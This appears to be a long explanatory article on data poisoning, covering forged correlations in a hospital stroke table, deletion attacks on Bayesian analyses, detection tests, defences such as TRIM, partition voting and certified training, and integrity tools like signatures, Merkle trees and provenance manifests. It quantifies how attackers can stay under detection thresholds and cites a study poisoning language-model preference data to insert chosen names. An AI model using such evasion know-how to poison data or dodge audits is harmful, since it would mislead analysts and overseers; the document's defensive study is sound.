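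The simulated attacker sees every p-value and knows which effects are real. Chen and colleagues argue that picking large p-values at random would work nearly as well, since most tests have no real effect. The attacker faces a greater difficulty because a database stores records, not p-values. In the stroke table of 10,000 patients, it took 30 swaps to push the p-value below 0.05. Getting it below 0.0001, the first threshold in the hospital's list, would take 59. Correcting for 1,000 tests therefore about doubles the number of swaps needed to forge one result, and some of the neighbouring results may then be forged without further swaps.

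### Bayesian conclusions and decisions

Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for the unknown quantities and updates it with the data. Analysts can use the updated distribution, called the posterior, to estimate those quantities and to make decisions by calculating the expected loss of each option. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, November 2026) examines attackers who only delete or duplicate genuine records, so no record in the altered table contains a false value.

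An attack gives each record i a weight wᵢ, which is 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if the attacker leaves it alone and 2 if there are two copies. For any quantity h that the attacker wants to shift, a small change in the weight has the effect

∂E[h]/∂wᵢ = Cov(h, log-likelihood of record i)

E[h] is the posterior average of h, and the log-likelihood measures how well a set of parameter values explains the record. If the parameter values that explain a record well also tend to make h large, the covariance between h and the log-likelihood is positive, and deleting the record lowers E[h]. The attacker can estimate this covariance from posterior draws, which standard software produces. Deleting many records changes the posterior and therefore the covariances, so in the better attacks the attacker recalculates them between deletions.

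One experiment used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. The original analysis linked frequent flooding to higher zinc levels, with a coefficient of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. An attack that deleted 20 samples, or 13%, reduced the coefficient to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. The deleted samples came from all along the river and included more than the obvious outliers. A simpler attack, which deleted the 20 samples that individually most supported a flooding effect, did much worse.

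The other experiment targeted a regulator's decision about whether a new home in Lake County needs protective work against radon. The regulator uses measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota. The work costs 2,000 units of money and the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so the work is worthwhile. Naveiro and colleagues allowed the attacker to delete only records of homes outside Lake County. Deleting seven records from five other counties reduced the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision.

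This works because the model pools information across the state, so records from elsewhere affect the estimate for Lake County, especially when a county has few measurements of its own. An inspector who checked every Lake County record would find nothing wrong. However, Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was already close. The seven deletions lowered the expected cost by less than 10%, and changing the decision for a home with an expected cost of 4,000 would have required a much larger attack.

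### How fragile honest results are

Economists had already asked how many records they could remove before a finding changed, because surveys lose records even without an attacker. People move away before a survey ends, refuse to answer, or have their answers lost, and they are rarely a random sample. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) introduced a fast way to find the small group of records whose removal changes a result most.

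Testing every group of records is impractical even for small studies. There are more than a billion ways to leave out four of 400 records, so an analysis that takes one second would need over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead estimate the effect of removing each record separately, sort the records by this effect and add up the largest effects. They then rerun the analysis once without the selected records. If the finding changes, it is certainly fragile, because removing those records was enough to change it.

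In a study of a microcredit programme in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. In the Oregon Medicaid experiment, which studied public health insurance, removing less than 1% of the sample changed the sign of the estimated effects on certain health outcomes. Other results held even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

Large samples and small standard errors do not prevent a conclusion from being reversed by removing a small share of the records. Suppose a million measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.02. The average is 20 standard errors above zero, so chance is not a serious explanation. But the highest 1% of the measurements average about 2.7, and removing them lowers the overall average by about 0.027, which makes it negative. The same would happen with a hundred million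 measurements, because the share that must be removed depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread of individual records, and this ratio does not improve as the sample grows.

Fragility can also come from the structure of the data. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) proves that extreme sensitivity to a handful of records is very unlikely in well-behaved data, even when the model is wrong, and recommends investigating its source when it occurs. In one dataset on night-time lights, the influential records came from only a few countries and years. With Huber regression, which gives less weight to large residuals, over 50% more records had to be removed to reverse the conclusion. Failing to find a small group of records that reverses a conclusion is weaker evidence than finding one, because the fast methods don't always find the most influential group. *Approximations to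 Worst-Case Data Dropping* shows that many of these methods can miss real fragility even in ordinary linear regression.

### Why fragility is not evidence of tampering

After 30 swaps, the result in the stroke table is only just statistically significant, and removing two patients who took the drug and had a stroke makes it insignificant again. This fragility does not show that the data was forged, because genuine data with the same counts would give an equally fragile result.

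A stable result does not prove that the data are genuine either. If an attacker makes 250 swaps, so that the risks appear to be 15% and 5%, the finding stays significant until the analyst removes about 480 of the 10,000 records. This test therefore makes the heavily forged table look far more trustworthy than the slightly forged one.

The same applies to individual records. The Mexican household, for example, may simply have had an unusually good or bad year. Kim warns that the size of a movement in the audit does not establish whether anyone manipulated the data. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding fragile results and recommend treating them as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations.

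A list of influential records is still useful to an investigator with limited time. If someone forged a fragile result with a few high-leverage records, the list probably includes them, so the hospital can compare these entries with the pharmacy's files before checking thousands of others. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes a search that handles millions of records and can help find contamination and duplicates. It also acknowledges that an attacker could use the same search to choose which records to add or remove.

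## Finding planted correlations and limiting their influence

To find out whether anyone forged the data, the hospital needs correct figures to compare its table with. If it has none, it can still train its models in ways that limit the effect of a small number of false records.

### From row counts to combinations of columns

Mohus and colleagues rank poisoning attacks by the simplest comparison that would expose them to a defender who knew the correct figures. A level-0 attack changes the number of records. A level-1 attack changes how often the values in a single column occur. A level-2 attack, such as associative poisoning, preserves both but changes how often values in two columns occur together. Attacks on combinations of three or more columns can also preserve how often each pair of values occurs together.

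The simplest checks miss many alterations. Counting rows exposes added or deleted records, unless the attacker deletes one genuine record for every false one added. Checking each column separately exposes only changes larger than chance would produce. In the 10,000-patient stroke table, an attacker who made no swaps needed 61 false strokes to make the drug look dangerous. If the true stroke rate is 10%, the number of strokes in such a table typically varies by about 30 by chance. A hospital that checks 200 columns this way and wants few false alarms would have to set its threshold at about 110 extra strokes, so it would miss the 61 false ones.

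Checking every pair of features is practical for an ordinary table, although Mohus and colleagues consider it infeasible. A table with 200 columns has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. Counting the combinations of values for every pair in 10,000 records takes about 200 million simple steps, which a laptop can finish in seconds. If the hospital knows the correct marginal distributions, it has to store only one more number for each pair of yes-or-no columns. The work grows with the square of the number of columns, which is manageable for most databases.

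Larger combinations are harder to check, because the same 200 columns form 1.3 million groups of three, 65 million groups of four and 2.5 billion groups of five. An attacker can also plant a pattern that appears only when three columns are examined together. Suppose half of the patients in the stroke table are women, and half of each sex took the drug. The attacker makes 100 swaps among the women that raise the apparent stroke risk with the drug, and 100 swaps among the men that lower it. The drug now appears to raise the risk for women from 6% to 14% and to lower it for men from 14% to 6%. Any two of the three columns (drug, sex and stroke) are still exactly as unrelated as before, so checking every pair does not reveal the pattern.

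Photographs and free text don't come with a fixed list of columns. Mohus and colleagues point out that an attacker can link any two features, including ones nobody has labelled. A developer could check whether lipstick and open mouths occur together too often in a set of portraits, because both features are already labelled. To check for a link between hats and background colours, the developer would first have to think of that pair and then train a classifier to find both.

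### The price of many comparisons

At the usual 5% threshold, a test of 19,900 unrelated pairs would raise about 995 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction avoids this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0000025. The chi-square value must then exceed about 22.2 instead of 3.84. Reaching that value in the stroke table takes 71 swaps, so an attacker who stops at 70 passes the check. In an analysis of that pair alone, 30 swaps were enough for significance.

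How much harm can pass depends on the size of the table:

| Patients | Most swaps that pass (approx.) | Apparent risks with and without the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 22 | 14.4% and 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 70 | 11.4% and 8.6% |
| 100,000 | 223 | 10.4% and 9.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 706 | 10.14% and 9.86% |

In a large database, the pairwise check would catch any false correlation strong enough to change a doctor's decision. But in a table of 1,000 patients, it could miss one that makes the drug appear to more than double the risk of stroke.

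These figures assume that the hospital knows the exact relation between the drug and strokes. Usually it has to estimate this from other data, which also vary by chance. If the hospital used a reference table of another 10,000 patients, the attacker could make about 100 swaps before the difference between the two tables stood out. A hospital without any reference can test only whether two columns are related, and thousands of pairs in a medical database really are related.

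Checking fewer pairs makes the test more sensitive. If the hospital cares only about strokes, it can test just the 199 pairs that include the stroke column, and 55 swaps would then trigger an alarm. But an attacker who knows which pairs the hospital checks can plant a correlation in a different pair.

### Why filters for unusual records fail

Many defences look for suspicious records instead of suspicious patterns. They work well against impossible values, such as a patient's age of 400, but a planted correlation can consist entirely of records that look ordinary. After 250 swaps, the stroke table contains 750 patients recorded as having taken the drug and had a stroke. The 250 false records are identical to the other 500 in both columns.

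Robust regression methods such as Huber regression and RANSAC have the same weakness. RANSAC fits a line to random subsets of the data and rejects records that lie too far from it. Jagielski and colleagues found that neither method was reliable against false records designed to resemble genuine ones. In one test on house prices, the prediction error was more than three times as large with Huber regression as with no defence.

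Another method, Reject On Negative Impact, trains a model with and without each record and discards the record if it makes predictions worse. This had some success with spam filters, because a single email can contain the whole dictionary and so have a large effect. In the stroke table, one swap changes the drug's coefficient by only 0.04 percentage points, so no single record has a noticeable effect. If the predictions are tested on data from the same altered table, the method may even favour the false records, because they help the model predict the false pattern.

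Backdoor detectors often examine a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an example. Training images with the same trigger tend to produce similar activations, which may form a separate cluster within their class or spread the class's activations in an unusual direction. In the experiments that linked lipstick with open mouths, every added example was an unaltered portrait without a trigger. Its activations should look like those of any other portrait of a woman with lipstick and an open mouth, because the poisoning changes only the number of such portraits. Mohus and colleagues reviewed these and other existing defences and concluded that none could counter associative poisoning.

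### A detection guarantee and its exclusions

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee et al., 2025) proves that a successful attack of a certain kind always leaves a detectable difference. Its Conformal Separability Test compares a suspect dataset with one known to be clean. For a given input and each possible label, the test calculates the share of examples in each dataset that look at least as strange as the input paired with that label. A very low share means that the label is implausible given that dataset.

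Suppose the input is a stop sign with a yellow sticker. In the clean data, "stop" scores 0.60 and "speed limit" 0.01. In the suspect data, "stop" scores 0.02 and "speed limit" 0.70. The test takes the lower score for each label, 0.02 for "stop" and 0.01 for "speed limit", and then the higher of these two, 0.02. This is below a threshold of 0.05, so no label is plausible according to both datasets, and the test reports poisoning. If the two datasets were independent and untampered, the probability of such a false alarm would be at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

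In experiments with small photographs and traffic signs, the test performed about as well against visible patches as the best earlier method. It missed 9% of items poisoned by Witches' Brew, a subtler attack that slightly alters images but not their labels, and wrongly flagged 3% of clean items.

The guarantee covers attacks that add a trigger to existing examples. Esfandiari and colleagues say their definition excludes attacks that add items to force a spurious correlation. They believe their framework could detect these attacks too, but they have no suitable measure of the attacks' success and leave this for future work. The proof also covers only classification, not regression, and requires a clean dataset for comparison. A planted link between two ordinary columns poses a further problem, because there is no input like the stop sign with a sticker on which the two datasets would clearly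 disagree.

### When no test can succeed

Some alterations are impossible to detect from the altered data alone. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) considers a single column of values drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who has seen the values can raise or lower each one by a fixed amount *a*, or leave it unchanged. The defender knows the bell curve and *a*, but not the original values.

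Whether detection is possible depends on the share of values that the attacker leaves unchanged. The critical share is

G(a) = (4/π) [exp(−π²/2a²) − ⅓ exp(−9π²/2a²) + ⅕ exp(−25π²/2a²) − …]

If the attacker leaves less than a fraction G of the values unchanged, a large enough sample allows a reliable test. If the attacker can leave slightly more than G unchanged, it has a strategy that no test can detect noticeably better than guessing. For changes of one standard deviation, G is about 0.9%, so the attacker can alter 99% of the values undetected. For two standard deviations the attacker can alter about 63%, and for three about 27%.

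An attacker who sees the data first can hide an alteration by choosing which values to raise and which to lower so that the results form the same bell curve again. If the attacker instead has to decide in advance whether to move each of 10,000 values up or down by 0.3, the variance rises from 1 to about 1.09. Chance would typically change it by only 0.014, so the alteration is obvious. An attacker who has seen the values can also move every one of them by 0.3, but practically no test will detect it.

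This result applies to a defender who has only the altered column. In a real table, changing nearly every blood pressure value would disturb the column's relationships with age, weight and medication, which a pairwise check could detect. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to preserve those relationships too, or change far fewer values.

### Replicating a finding on trusted data

The hospital can also test the finding itself on trusted reference data instead of looking for altered records. It could use records from a hospital that shares no staff or software with it, or a new sample of patients whose details a nurse checks against paper files. If the drug really triples the risk of stroke, the trusted data should show it too. Since the hospital is testing only one relation, it doesn't need to correct for 19,900 comparisons.

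Checking a claim of a large effect takes little trusted data, but small false effects are harder to refute and also easier to plant. If the true risks were 15% with the drug and 5% without it, a study of about 280 patients, half of them on the drug, would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If such a study finds nothing, the hospital has good reason to doubt its table. For risks of 10.6% and 9.4%, which 30 swaps were enough to fake, the same test would require about 19,600 patients, nearly twice as many as the original database contains.

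A failed replication does not prove tampering. The drug may be dangerous only for the older patients whom the first hospital treats, or its doctors may prescribe a higher dose. The original result may also be due to chance. A successful replication can also be misleading, because confounding can produce the same association in every unaltered database. And if both hospitals bought their records from the same vendor, the two datasets may contain the same false entries.

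Data from several sites allow a similar test even if the hospital cannot fully trust any of them. Suppose the 10,000 records come from ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each, and an attacker controls one of them. That hospital has only 100 strokes, so the attacker can make at most 50 swaps. In the pooled table the risks become 11% and 9%, a highly significant difference. But the compromised hospital reports risks of 20% and 0%, while the other nine show no difference. Leaving out one hospital at a time would quickly identify the source.

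An attacker with access to the combined database can spread the same 50 swaps evenly, five to each hospital. Every site then shows risks of 11% and 9%. The difference is too small to be significant at any single site, but the pooled result looks more trustworthy than before because the sites agree. This check therefore protects against a dishonest contributor but not against someone who alters the data after it is combined. It can also raise false alarms about honest hospitals whose patients or treatments differ from the rest.

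### TRIM: keeping the records that fit

When no trusted data are available, an analyst can try to limit the influence of false records during training. TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues developed for linear regression, needs the total number of records, N, and an estimate of how many of them are false. Subtracting the false ones leaves n genuine records. It then works as follows:

1. Choose n records at random and fit the regression to them.
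2. Measure how far each of the N records lies from the fitted line.
3. Keep the n records closest to the line and fit the regression again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

TRIM always stops eventually, and in the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most. In the earlier example, adding one false record at (5, 5) to 100 unrelated records raised the slope from 0 to 0.2. If the first random choice includes the false record, that record lies 4 units above the line, while a typical record lies about 1 unit from it. TRIM therefore drops the false record, and the slope returns to 0.

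The false record at (20, 5) is harder to remove because it ends up only 1 unit from the line. The squared errors typically add up to about 98 if TRIM keeps this record and drops the worst-fitting genuine one, compared with 100 if it drops the false record. TRIM therefore tends to keep the false record. Jagielski and colleagues exclude such extreme values by scaling every column to between 0 and 1 and assuming that false records stay within that range.

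They also prove a limit on the damage. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones. If TRIM finds the best possible selection, there is a group of at least (1 − α)n genuine records on which the average squared error is at most

1 + α/(1 − α)

times the error of a regression trained only on genuine data. With one false record for every five genuine ones, the factor is 1.25. TRIM does not always find the best selection, but in most of the experiments, on drug doses, loans and house prices, its error was within 1% of that of the clean model. This held up much better than Huber regression, RANSAC or Reject On Negative Impact did.

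The limit applies to prediction error, however, and a model can meet it while still producing a false finding. In the example with (5, 5), the false slope was statistically significant but raised the error on the genuine records by only 4%. A guarantee that allows an increase of 25% therefore provides little evidence that a coefficient is real.

TRIM also depends on an estimate of how many records are false. If the estimate is too low, some false records stay in the data, and if it is too high, TRIM discards genuine records of unusual patients.

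TRIM was not designed for yes-or-no outcomes, and applying it to them can strengthen a planted correlation. After 250 swaps in the stroke table, 500 records are false, and the model predicts risks of 15% with the drug and 5% without it. TRIM first removes the records that fit the model worst, which are the 250 strokes among patients who did not take the drug, all of them genuine. It then removes 250 of the 750 strokes among patients who took it. In the remaining data, the risks are 10.5% with the drug and 0% without it.

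### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence that guarantees an individual prediction won't change if the training data contains a limited number of false records, without having to find them. It divides the data into groups, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Adding or deleting a record affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

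A hash function assigns each record to a group based on the record's own contents. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives the formula for this rule. Training must be deterministic so that an unchanged group always produces the same model.

Suppose 250 models vote on whether a patient will have a stroke, and 180 say no while 70 say yes. Each vote that switches from no to yes reduces the lead of 110 by two. After 55 switches the vote is tied at 125 each, and a fixed rule breaks the tie. The prediction is therefore safe against 55 insertions or deletions if ties go to "no", and against 54 if they go to "yes".

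Editing a record is equivalent to deleting the old version and inserting a new one. The new version may belong to a different group, so one edit can change two votes, and the guarantee covers only 27 edits. A swap edits two records, so the guarantee covers only 13 swaps.

If the hospital knows that an attacker can alter only the stroke column, it can assign patients to groups without using that column, so that an edit never moves a record to another group. The same vote would then withstand about 55 edits, or 27 swaps, which is still fewer than the 30 swaps that make the drug's effect statistically significant.

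Achieving this guarantee lowers accuracy because each model trains on so little data. With 250 groups, each model would have about 40 patients, only four of whom had a stroke. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their predictions against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that models can learn to recognise from few examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, they could guarantee at least half against nine added images.

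A better voting scheme may not improve on this much. According to the lethal dose conjecture, if a learner needs at least n clean records to predict correctly, a dataset of N records can tolerate only about N/n false ones. For a pattern that takes 100 patients to learn, a database of 10,000 patients could tolerate roughly 100 false records. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few records as possible.

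The voting guarantee makes the worst-case assumption that one false record is enough to change any model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many training labels an attacker would have to change to win each model's vote. They then find the combination of votes that would change the result with the fewest changed labels. If it took three changed labels to win the vote of each of the 180 models in the example, the attacker would need about 165 changes instead of 55.

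This allows fewer, larger groups. On CIFAR-10, ten groups withstood 219 changed labels in the median case, compared with 173 for 1,000 groups. On MNIST, 12 groups withstood 356 and 1,200 groups withstood 82. In some experiments, a single model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than any vote. On CIFAR-10, it still had some guaranteed predictions after 1,000 changed labels, 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi's method guaranteed none beyond 500.

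These results cover only changes to labels. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model, but only approximate for real networks. It also relies on settings that make the model respond weakly to each training example. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that these settings may not give the best accuracy on clean data, although they found that accuracy competitive.

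Linked records are another difficulty, because altering one patient's record might change which group another patient's record belongs to. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts the vote to such data. Its guarantee depends on how many groups a single altered item can affect, so the grouping method should keep this number as low as possible. It also lets all the models share data known to be clean without weakening the guarantee. A hospital could do this with columns copied from a trusted national register.

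Voting can also protect language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) used an ensemble of 20 models that voted on each word or piece of a word. The attack altered 10% of the examples used to teach the models which answers people prefer, in order to insert a chosen name or topic into their answers. For "Trump", the attack's success rate fell from 35.7% with a single model to 1.5% with the ensemble, and for "Starbucks" from 24.3% to 1.6%. These results are better than the guarantee alone would suggest, but they were measured against one attack. The developer also has to run 20 models for every answer.

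Partition voting protects best against attacks on individual predictions, which require altering only a few records. It is much less useful against a false correlation of a chosen strength. The 250 swaps in the stroke table alter 500 records, enough to reach all 250 groups. Each group then contains roughly the same false pattern, so the models trained on them vote for it.

### Certified training

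Certified training keeps a single model and calculates how much an attacker could have changed it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a range of possible values for each model parameter. At every training step, it calculates the largest and smallest change that a given number of false records could cause and widens the range accordingly. The final ranges contain every model the attacker could have produced. If all of these models make the same prediction for a patient, the prediction is certified.

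Suppose training uses the same 1,000 records at every step and limits each record's push on a parameter to between −1 and 1. Ten false records can change the average push by at most 10 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.02. If each step moves the parameter by a tenth of the average push, the attacker can shift it by 0.002 per step, or 0.2 after 100 steps. The parameter's range of possible values actually widens faster than this, because once the parameter is uncertain, the genuine records' pushes become uncertain too.

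With the calculation, training usually takes less than twice as long. In a comparison on MNIST, the calculation took a few seconds, while training a voting ensemble of 3,000 models took about 20 hours. But the ensemble gave stronger guarantees in every scenario tested. The ranges are too wide partly because the method assumes the attacker can choose the worst false records separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to use the same records for all of them.

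Meaningful guarantees also require compromises in training. Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches of data or fewer passes through it, and for MNIST they reduced each image to 32 numbers. In another test, they took a model that could distinguish normal from abnormal retinal scans and trained it further on a type of abnormality it had not seen before. The extra training improved its ordinary accuracy, but once the guarantee had to allow for false labels on 20% of the new scans in each batch, the guaranteed accuracy was no better than the original model's accuracy. Beyond that point, a hospital that relied only on the guarantee would have no reason to use the new scans. Changing the limit on how much each record could affect the model could raise the guaranteed accuracy, but it would lower ordinary accuracy.

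Tighter ranges take much longer to compute. In a small test with 128 records and one changed label, the fast method took 2.2 seconds, and the widths of its ranges added up to 340. Treating the whole training run as a single optimisation problem reduced the total to 15 but took 54 minutes, even though the model had only ten parameters.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, went further by including the model's test predictions in the same optimisation problem. Solving it gives the most damaging attack within the attacker's budget, and therefore the exact accuracy that remains. The method worked for linear models trained on between 80 and 320 records. On datasets this small, the faster methods could guarantee an accuracy of only 0%. With 100 records, the exact method could prove within an hour that it had found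 the worst attack only if the attacker changed five labels or fewer. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid but inexact limit. The 30 swaps that make the stroke result significant change 60 labels among 10,000 records, far more than this method can yet handle exactly.

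## Protecting stored data against alteration

After 30 swaps, the stroke table has the same totals as before, and the hospital cannot tell from its four counts that the correlation is false. But a copy saved the day before would differ from the table in exactly 60 entries. If the hospital keeps that copy, or a short code calculated from it, where the attacker cannot reach it, it can detect the change without knowing anything about the drug. Hashes, signatures and ledgers all rely on such a comparison, but they differ in what a successful check proves and whom the hospital must still trust.

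### Permissions and separate duties

Access control determines which accounts can read, add, edit or delete records. A nurse's account might be able to add a diagnosis but not change one from last year, while an analyst's account can only read. Programs also need limits, because an attacker who exploits an SQL injection flaw gets whatever database permissions the program has. A program that only displays records should therefore use a database account that cannot write.

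Separation of duties requires more than one person to complete a sensitive action. For example, one clerk requests a correction to a stored outcome, and a colleague checks the paper file before approving it. An attacker then needs two stolen passwords or an accomplice. A different team should also keep the log of changes on a different machine, because otherwise a database administrator can edit the data and then the log.

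These rules make tampering harder, but an analyst who receives a table cannot tell from its contents whether everyone followed the rules while the table was in storage.

### Hashes and keyed codes

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single entry produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hospital's table has the same hash on Friday as it had on Monday, the table is the same. Even one swap would change the hash, although every column total would stay the same.

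However, anyone can calculate a hash, so an attacker who can edit both the table and the file that contains its hash will replace both. The hash therefore has to be stored where the attacker cannot change it. A mismatch also doesn't show who changed the data or why, and the change may be harmless.

A message authentication code solves the problem of the replaced hash by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so an attacker who edits the table cannot produce the matching code without the key. Authenticated encryption attaches such a code to encrypted data. But everyone who checks the code needs the same key, and anyone with the key can also create valid codes. If ten analysts have it, a valid code shows only that one of the key holders produced it. This is good enough between two computers in one hospital, but less useful between a hospital and a data vendor who may later disagree about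 who changed a record, because either could have made the code.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps a private key for signing and publishes another for checking, so people can check a signature without being able to forge one.

To sign records with the RSA method, the signer chooses two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N and a number e. The private key is a number d for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 3 and q = 11, N is 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20. If e is 3, then d is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. Suppose a record's hash is 4. The signer divides 4⁷ = 16,384 by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by dividing 16³ = 4,096 by 33, which leaves 4 again. If somebody has changed the record, its hash is no longer 4 and the check fails. Real systems use far larger numbers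 and pad the hash in a prescribed way.

Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can calculate the private key. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that a practical way of factoring real keys would let an attacker sign anything, even if the software had no faults. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports easier ways both to forge signatures and to factor keys of 1,024 bits, a legacy size. This is a good reason to retire old signature keys, although keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A hospital with an archive signed under 1,024-bit keys should sign it again with a stronger key while it still has reason to trust the old signatures.

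In guidance issued in May 2025, NSA and its partner agencies recommend that new signatures use standards designed to resist quantum computers, such as ML-DSA. Martin (2026) writes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic has published new methods that a quantum computer could use against ML-DSA, but that they pose no immediate threat.

A signature protects only the data it covers. If a laboratory signs only "stroke: yes", an attacker can move the signed entry to another patient's record, where it will still pass the check. To prevent this, the laboratory has to sign the patient's number, the column name and the value together. It should also include a version number that the hospital keeps track of. Otherwise an attacker could restore an outdated version of the record, whose signature is still valid.

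Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, propose signing each training example together with its label, so that changing either makes the signature check fail. An attacker would then have to tamper with examples before anyone labels them, or get hired as a labeller and give enough wrong labels to matter without being noticed. Both routes affect only new data, so the developer can go back to an earlier version. Having several people label each example also makes a dishonest labeller less effective.

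Unlike robust training, signing the data doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. Raff and colleagues also argue that most companies don't need robust training against poisoning because such attacks are very unlikely. They base that estimate on their judgement and on how few real cases they found. Planted correlations can easily go unnoticed, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, but this uncertainty doesn't weaken the case for signing the data.

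### Merkle trees

If the hospital puts one signature on the whole table, a recipient needs the whole table to check it. If it signs each record separately, the recipient can check one record but cannot tell whether others are missing. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, lets recipients check records one at a time against a single signature that covers the whole table.

The hospital hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, called the root, and signs the root. To prove that a record belongs to the table, the hospital supplies the record and the neighbouring hash at each level. The recipient then calculates

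a₁ = H(a₀ | b₀), a₂ = H(a₁ | b₁), and so on up to the root

where H is the hash function, a₀ is the record's hash, each b is a neighbouring hash, and the vertical bar means joining two codes together. If the final result matches the signed root, the record was in the table when the hospital signed it.

With eight records, the proof contains three hashes. With a million, it contains 20, because doubling 1 twenty times gives 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof takes 640 bytes, and a billion records would need only ten more hashes. A patient could use such a proof to check their own record without receiving anyone else's. The hospital should add a random number to each record before hashing it, because someone who receives a neighbouring hash could otherwise try likely contents until one matched.

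The hospital can also use the tree to find which records were altered. If the roots of yesterday's and today's trees differ, it compares each of the two branches below today's root with yesterday's version and follows any that have changed, repeating this down to the altered records. In a million records, it could find 60 altered ones with at most about 2,400 comparisons.

### Append-only databases and snapshots

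An ordinary database overwrites the old value when someone edits a record. An append-only database keeps the old value and stores the correction as a new entry. If an attacker swapped stroke diagnoses between 30 pairs of patients, the database would contain 60 new corrections, half adding a stroke and half removing one. That would be unusual for a month in most hospitals, but the database only records the corrections, so someone has to review them to notice the pattern.

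In a ledger database, each entry includes the hash of the one before, which makes this history harder to rewrite. If someone alters entry 5,000, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 5,001. The attacker can correct that copy, but doing so changes the hash of entry 5,001, so every later entry has to be recalculated too. An administrator who controls the whole ledger could do this quickly, so the hospital can regularly send the latest hash to a regulator or another hospital. A rewritten ledger would then not match the hash held outside.

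Versioned snapshots are dated copies of the whole database that nobody can edit. An analyst can record which snapshot a model was trained on, and the hospital can return to an earlier one after an attack. A snapshot of the rows used for a prediction also keeps any false row that an attacker later deletes. But if the hospital takes its first snapshot after the swaps, that snapshot will contain the forged table.

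An attacker could exploit the timing of snapshots by making false edits to a Wikipedia article shortly before the copying process reaches it. The NSA recommends copying the articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough for a review before publication. Both measures force an attacker to keep the false text in place for longer, but they work only if reviewers recognise it as false, which is doubtful for small changes that look reasonable.

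### Provenance manifests and verifiable training

Training data often passes through several organisations, each of which may clean, combine or relabel it. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system called VAMP that tracks these steps. Whoever creates a dataset also creates and signs a manifest, a file that contains hashes of the data and labels along with a description. For a large dataset, the manifest can contain a hash for each portion, so a training program can check each batch of records while loading it.

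A derived dataset's manifest points to the manifest of the original dataset, and a model's manifest points to the datasets used to train it. An investigator who finds a false record can therefore work out which organisation supplied it and which models need retraining. VAMP also hashes the software, so if an insider alters the script that cleans the data, the script's hash will no longer match.

Stokes and colleagues add a shared ledger because a signature doesn't prove its date. The date comes from the signer's computer, and an attacker can set the computer's clock to any time. The ledger preserves the order in which manifests arrived. If someone steals a signing key, the hospital can still trust signatures the ledger recorded before the theft and re-examine the rest.

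VAMP depends on the security of its own servers, the computers where people create manifests, and the authorities that confirm who owns each key. An intruder who controls a data supplier's computer could replace the data just before the supplier signs it, and the altered data would pass every later check.

A developer could also train a model on one dataset and sign a manifest that names another. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), a proposal from Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), describes a way to check for this. The developer builds a Merkle tree from the model's initial settings, the training method, the hashes of the training data and the order in which the program used the data, then signs the tree's root. Repeating the training with the same inputs should produce an identical model, so an inspector can do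 this and compare the result with the developer's model.

Repeating the whole training of a large model may be too expensive, so Berghoff suggests saving the model at regular points and repeating only randomly chosen stages between them. If there are m stages, the developer gave false information about a of them and the inspector checks v, the chance of missing all the false ones is about

exp(−av/m)

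If five of 2,500 training stages are false, an inspector who checks 50 has roughly a 90% chance of finding none of them. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the inspector would have to repeat about 1,130 stages, or 45% of the training. A dishonest developer could also put a lot of undeclared training into a single stage, which 50 checks would have only a 2% chance of finding.

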